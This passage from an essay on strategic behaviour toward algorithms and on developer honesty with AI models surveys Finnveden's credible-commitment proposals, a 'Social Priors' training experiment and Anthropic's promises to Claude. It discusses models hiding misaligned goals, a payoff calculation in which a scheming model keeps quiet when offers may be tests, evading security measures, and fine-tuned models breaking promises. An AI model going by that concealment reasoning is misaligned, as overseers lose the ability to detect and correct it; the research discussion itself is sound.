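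The readers who promote a neglected author have a stronger case, since they mainly help people the service is failing. The service could make their campaign unnecessary by putting more effort into learning minority tastes. But another group could use the same method to spread propaganda. The Data Skeptic podcast episode *Collective Altruism in Recommender Systems*, an interview with Fedorova, discusses how hard it is for platforms to distinguish coordinated people from bots. A rule against fake accounts is easier to justify than a rule against coordination, because it doesn't require the platform to decide whose cause is good.

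Some artists alter the images they publish so that AI models trained on them will learn the wrong things. An artist who never agreed to supply training data has no obligation to make it accurate, and a developer can avoid the problem by leaving her work out or paying for unaltered copies. But it would be wrong for her to secretly alter images and then sell them for training.

The clearest case for prevention is Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that pranksters taught to make racist remarks. The remarks harmed strangers, and Microsoft could not have satisfied the pranksters by treating them more fairly. It makes sense here to limit each person's influence and check new data before a model learns from it, provided these measures don't also silence honest minorities.

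For the other groups, an open channel would have to offer some of the influence they now get by changing their data. Drivers would need to know how the algorithm sets their pay and have representatives the company must negotiate with. Readers could use a setting to get more recommendations of unfamiliar authors. Li and colleagues recommend feedback tools that are more transparent and better suited to users' goals. Artists would need a way to refuse, and developers would have to respect it.

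A channel for making open requests to a company has to accept them from groups, because the company can easily ignore one driver's complaint, just as it can ignore one altered CV. The channel also has to be easy to use, or most people will leave the effort to others. The company should publish what it decided and why, so that people can see whether asking openly works. Some groups will still be refused, and may go back to changing their data in secret. The company would then have a better case for stopping them, because they would have had a fair chance to make their request openly.

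## Does it matter whether developers are honest with the models they train?

Developers behave strategically towards models too. A developer who wants to know whether a model would help with a fraud can invent one, choosing the details for their effect on the model. No real customer loses anything, and she may find a fault in time to fix it. But if models learn that much of what developers tell them is invented, they may not believe a developer who is telling the truth.

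In Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*, Lukas Finnveden worries that a model has little to check a developer's statements against, because developers largely control what it remembers and sees. Trusting a developer need only mean acting on what the developer says, so this worry doesn't depend on whether models have feelings.

Suppose training has accidentally given a model a goal that its developer didn't intend. The developer suspects this and offers a reward for owning up. By the measure of the model's own goal, the reward is worth 30, and owning up costs 10 because the developer will then restrict what it can do. If p is the chance that the offer is genuine, the model gains by owning up only if

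30 × p > 10

so p has to be above one-third. If nine in ten such offers are tests, the model does better to keep quiet. Say a confession is worth 100 to the developer and the reward costs the developer 30. A believable offer would then have left the developer 70 better off and the model 20.

The argument assumes that models learn from accounts of how people behave, that what they learn changes how they treat people, that developers will sometimes have an offer worth making, and that a model could tell an honest developer from a dishonest one.

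### Can a model learn distrust from what it reads?

Companies publish reports on how people use chatbots, including for fraud, and later models may train on those reports. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) tested how such training could affect a model. They had a language model write four sets of articles, policy briefs and forum threads about 1,625 realistic uses of an AI assistant, such as surveying a field of research. Each set covered the same tasks but gave users a different usual motive: helping others, exploiting others, getting ahead by fair means, or simply finishing the task.

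The researchers then trained separate copies of Qwen3-32B, an open model, on over 12,000 documents from each set. They call the copies trained on documents about helpful users "prosocial" and those trained on documents about exploitative users "antisocial."

In a trust game, each model had $10 of imaginary money and chose how much to send to another player. The amount sent was tripled, and the other player could send some back. When the models had no information about the other player's past, the prosocial ones predicted a larger return on the full $10 than the antisocial ones did. This held for people, users of AI assistants and AI agents, with the widest gap for users of AI assistants. Prosocial models also sent more than antisocial ones to people and to assistant users. Both kinds sent more than the original model did, even though the antisocial models had expressed much less trust in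 people than the prosocial ones on a questionnaire.

The next table shows how much money the models sent after seeing a record of ten earlier exchanges in which the other player had returned either a good share or very little.

| Other player | Record | Prosocial models sent | Antisocial models sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Generous | $8.6 | $7.3 |
| User of AI assistants | Generous | $8.6 | $3.7 |
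| Random device | Generous | $8.9 | $9.0 |
| Person | Exploitative | $4.3 | $0.1 |
| Random device | Exploitative | $5.4 | $7.2 |

A generous record led both kinds of model to send more, but antisocial models still sent assistant users only half as much as they sent other people with the same record. Both kinds of model expected an assistant user with a generous record to return about $15 if they sent $10, so either would have earned the most by sending everything, and low expectations don't explain the gap. The antisocial models also weren't just reluctant to part with money, since they sent $7.2 to a random device and almost nothing to a person with the same bad record.

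It is hard to explain as trust why the prosocial models sent $4.3 after ten exploitative exchanges, when both kinds of model sent nothing after three. More evidence that the other player kept the money should not have made them more generous. The results also varied between models. When Kumar and colleagues repeated the work with OLMo, another open model, the prosocial version again sent a stranger more than the antisocial one ($3.4 compared with $1.1), but it expected slightly less back.

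The antisocial Qwen models were also suspicious of ordinary users, seeing bad intentions behind 78 percent of harmless requests, compared with at most 2 percent for the other models. When a request could serve either a good or a bad purpose, evidence that the user's earlier requests were well meant made the other trained models much less suspicious but had no effect on the antisocial ones. This suspicion did not make the antisocial models safer, since they were more willing than the original model to help with malicious requests.

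The antisocial models were also bad at keeping agreements. In a simulated fishery, having one antisocial model share a lake with four ordinary ones led all 15 groups to run out of fish within the year. The antisocial models broke 82 percent of their promises to limit their catch. A model that has learnt to expect the worst of people might therefore be a poor partner even for an honest developer.

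The experiment is good evidence that text about people can change how a model treats them. When antisocial documents made up only 1 percent of the training material, models endorsed the antisocial account of users 64 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent after training on web text alone. But the documents were about users exploiting other people, not developers lying to models, and a model could learn that chatbot users exploit people and still believe its developer. The documents also stated their message as fact thousands of times, whereas real accounts of how people treat AI are mixed. The experiment leaves open whether scattered reports of developers' tests would have a similar effect, and whether a developer could undo it by being honest.

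### Is there anything to bargain about?

Trust matters less if developers will never have an offer that a model would want to accept. *Making deals with early schemers* concerns models that secretly work against their developers but would probably fail if they tried to seize power. Better models will soon replace them, so they might do better to take a payment. Nardo's *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* suggests that a model do safe and useful work for a fixed term, such as 2026 to 2028, and be compensated later, once people have checked that it kept its side of the deal.

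This reasoning doesn't apply to a model that could expect to win. It also assumes that a model's goals are stable enough for a payment to serve them. A reward can't tempt a model with no lasting preferences, just as extra pay can't help a rater with no opinion to form one. And if a model already wants to help, the developer can just ask. Deals are therefore useful only with models that have stable goals, don't already want to help, and couldn't expect to win, but those may be the models whose candour a developer most needs.

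### The case for deceiving models in tests

Some tests need to be believable. A model that recognises a test may behave well only until the test ends, in which case the developer learns little about what it would do with a real opportunity to cause harm. Developers cannot responsibly give it a real opportunity just to find out. They also need to test models in a variety of invented situations, to see how training carries over to situations that nobody planned for.

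False information can be a safeguard outside tests as well. A model that is wrong about the security measures around it is less able to evade them, and one that has learnt false details about making weapons is less useful to a terrorist.

A test can reveal a fault in any model, but a deal works only if the model has goals of its own, understands the offer and keeps its side. A company that had to choose should therefore keep the tests. Finnveden also wants to keep most of them, but he doesn't think companies usually have to choose. They could tell a model that some of what it has read about a subject is false, without revealing which parts. The model could still trust the company's offers, just as bank employees who know that their employer sends them fake phishing emails still trust their payslips.

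Research on how models behave in strange situations is harder to reconcile with trust, because researchers may need a model to believe almost anything, even that it is human. If any unusual offer could be an experiment, a model has reason to doubt all such offers. Finnveden suggests three ways to deal with this, which a company could combine.

### Never faking a deal

A company could decide in advance which situations call for trust and forbid its staff to fake them. Finnveden's list of such situations includes paying a model for evidence about its goals, for full effort on a test of its abilities, or for safety research. It also includes asking a model whether it consents to how the company uses it, promising it confidentiality in research on its welfare, and telling it that another copy of it has accepted a deal. Companies would also avoid faking offers from well-meaning outsiders.

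It is hard to define which kinds of deception developers should avoid. Finnveden considered a ban on making models falsely believe that they would gain by helping their developers, but dropped it because people trade favours in so many realistic situations. He judges past experiments case by case instead. One experiment in the *Sleeper Agents* paper would have broken his rule, because the situation closely resembled one that calls for trust and the researchers did not follow through when the model confessed. In another experiment, Ryan Greenblatt offered Claude a deal to reveal its disagreement with its training and kept the main promises, but the prompt also contained false statements about how Anthropic trains its models. Finnveden would have added a disclaimer that other information might be wrong but these promises would be kept.

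Outsiders can still make fake offers. Finnveden suggests teaching models that users may not be trustworthy, which is fairly easy in a chat window but harder when customers write the model's instructions or retrain it themselves. The company would also have to resist making fake offers itself, since they would let it test how models respond to offers without paying. Under this rule, it could run that test only if it was prepared to honour the offers.

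### A phrase that guarantees the truth

A company could instead reserve a particular phrase and promise never to lie to a model when the phrase is present. Researchers could still make things up when they leave the phrase out. In the earlier example, the model should own up if more than a third of the offers that carry the phrase are genuine, so the system could still work if people sometimes misused the phrase.

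Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026), a rough research note, proposes enclosing each guaranteed statement in a pair of tags that the company would train its models to recognise. Only designated administrators could use the tags, and the company would remove them from everyone else's messages. It would also log every use, and a compliance officer would review the log and publish a report each quarter.

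A user who can't get the real phrase past the filter might persuade a model that some other phrase is the real one. The company could train models to be sceptical of such claims. But it can't filter messages to a model that runs on someone else's computers, and some employees may have enough access to get around the filter. The company could use a secret cryptographic key instead of a phrase, but Finnveden knows of no way for a language model to check one without outside software, and the company could fake that software's output.

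Both proposals make an exception for models that have to withstand every possible input. Testers may lie to these models even when using the phrase, as long as the models have learnt not to rely on it. A company therefore has to choose between a model that it can test on everything and one that will believe the company's guarantees.

Developers would also be most tempted to misuse the phrase when models have good reason to believe it. A company that suspected a model of something serious could then get a confession by attaching the phrase to a false offer.

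### Making up for harm afterwards

Finnveden's remaining proposal allows deception to continue. The company promises that if a model harms its own interests by helping people, especially because someone deceived it, the company will later share enough of the benefit that the model has no reason to regret helping. A model that believes this promise can act as though the offer it receives is genuine.

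The company would have to save the model, and ideally the messages it received, so that people could later work out what the model was owed. Finnveden hopes that much more capable AI will eventually help with such investigations. He would base payment partly on what the model could have expected when it acted. If an action had a 1 percent chance of doing 1,000 units of good, a company could count it as worth 10 units whatever the outcome, instead of owing an enormous reward in the rare case where it succeeded.

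Such a promise has limits. It means nothing to a model whose goals concern only the next year, and no company could compensate a model for giving up an 80 percent chance of taking over the world. Nobody yet knows how to tell what would compensate a model. A swindler could also use the promise to reassure a model that the company will make up for any loss.

The company benefits now but would pay much later, and it may not exist by then. Forethought therefore proposes that, for now, the company only state its intent to pay if doing so wouldn't significantly harm its other interests. That condition would excuse the company when keeping its promise was expensive.

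### Why would a company keep its word?

In the example, a developer who fakes the offer gets a confession worth 100 and keeps the 30 it would have paid. The developer loses by lying only if the lie spoils later deals worth more than 30 to it. A model that could work this out might refuse genuine offers too. A customer notices when a company breaks its promise about a price, but a model may not remember that there was a promise, and no law protects it from fraud.

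Finnveden proposes that companies commit themselves publicly. Breaking a public promise is embarrassing, and people would discuss the promise online, so future models might encounter it in their training data. Years of argument among strangers would be much harder for a company to forge than a contract. Forethought would also forbid companies from removing reports of their own violations from that data. Both proposals rely on the untested hope that advanced models can tell real discussions from invented ones.

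*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* suggests making deals that both sides can complete and verify soon, rather than trying to make distant promises believable. For example, a developer might give a model computing time for a project of its choice before asking for anything more. This reduces the opportunity to cheat but limits what the developer can offer.

### What Anthropic has promised Claude

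In January 2026, Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the character and values it wants its Claude models to have. In *Claude's new constitution*, the company describes that document as written mainly for Claude and as the final authority on how Claude should behave.

In the document, Anthropic undertakes to explain its reasoning to Claude, tell Claude what it needs to know about its situation, and seek its feedback on major decisions that might affect it. Anthropic is more cautious about promising honesty. It cares about being honest with Claude but is still deciding how to balance this against using artificial scenarios to test behaviour that would be too dangerous to test for real. At the least, it hopes to find ways to "help Claude trust us when it counts." Finnveden's proposals have the same aim, but Anthropic's statement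 doesn't give employees a rule to follow. The commitment to tell Claude what it needs to know also doesn't rule out telling it false things.

Other promises are more definite. Anthropic has committed to keeping the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of every model it has released or used significantly in-house, for as long as the company exists. It makes exceptions for extreme cases, such as a legal order to delete them. It has also promised to interview models before retiring them and record any preferences they have about future models. Keeping the weights would make later compensation possible, although Anthropic hasn't promised any.

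Claude's opinion of Anthropic's promises is weak evidence that they are credible. Anthropic trains Claude on the constitution, so Claude might describe the company as trustworthy whether or not it keeps its word. A record of kept promises that outsiders could check would be better evidence for both people and models.

The constitution also asks Claude not to deceive Anthropic, and to behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested. Anthropic would have much less need to disguise its tests if it could be sure that Claude did this, but disguised tests are one of the main ways to find out.
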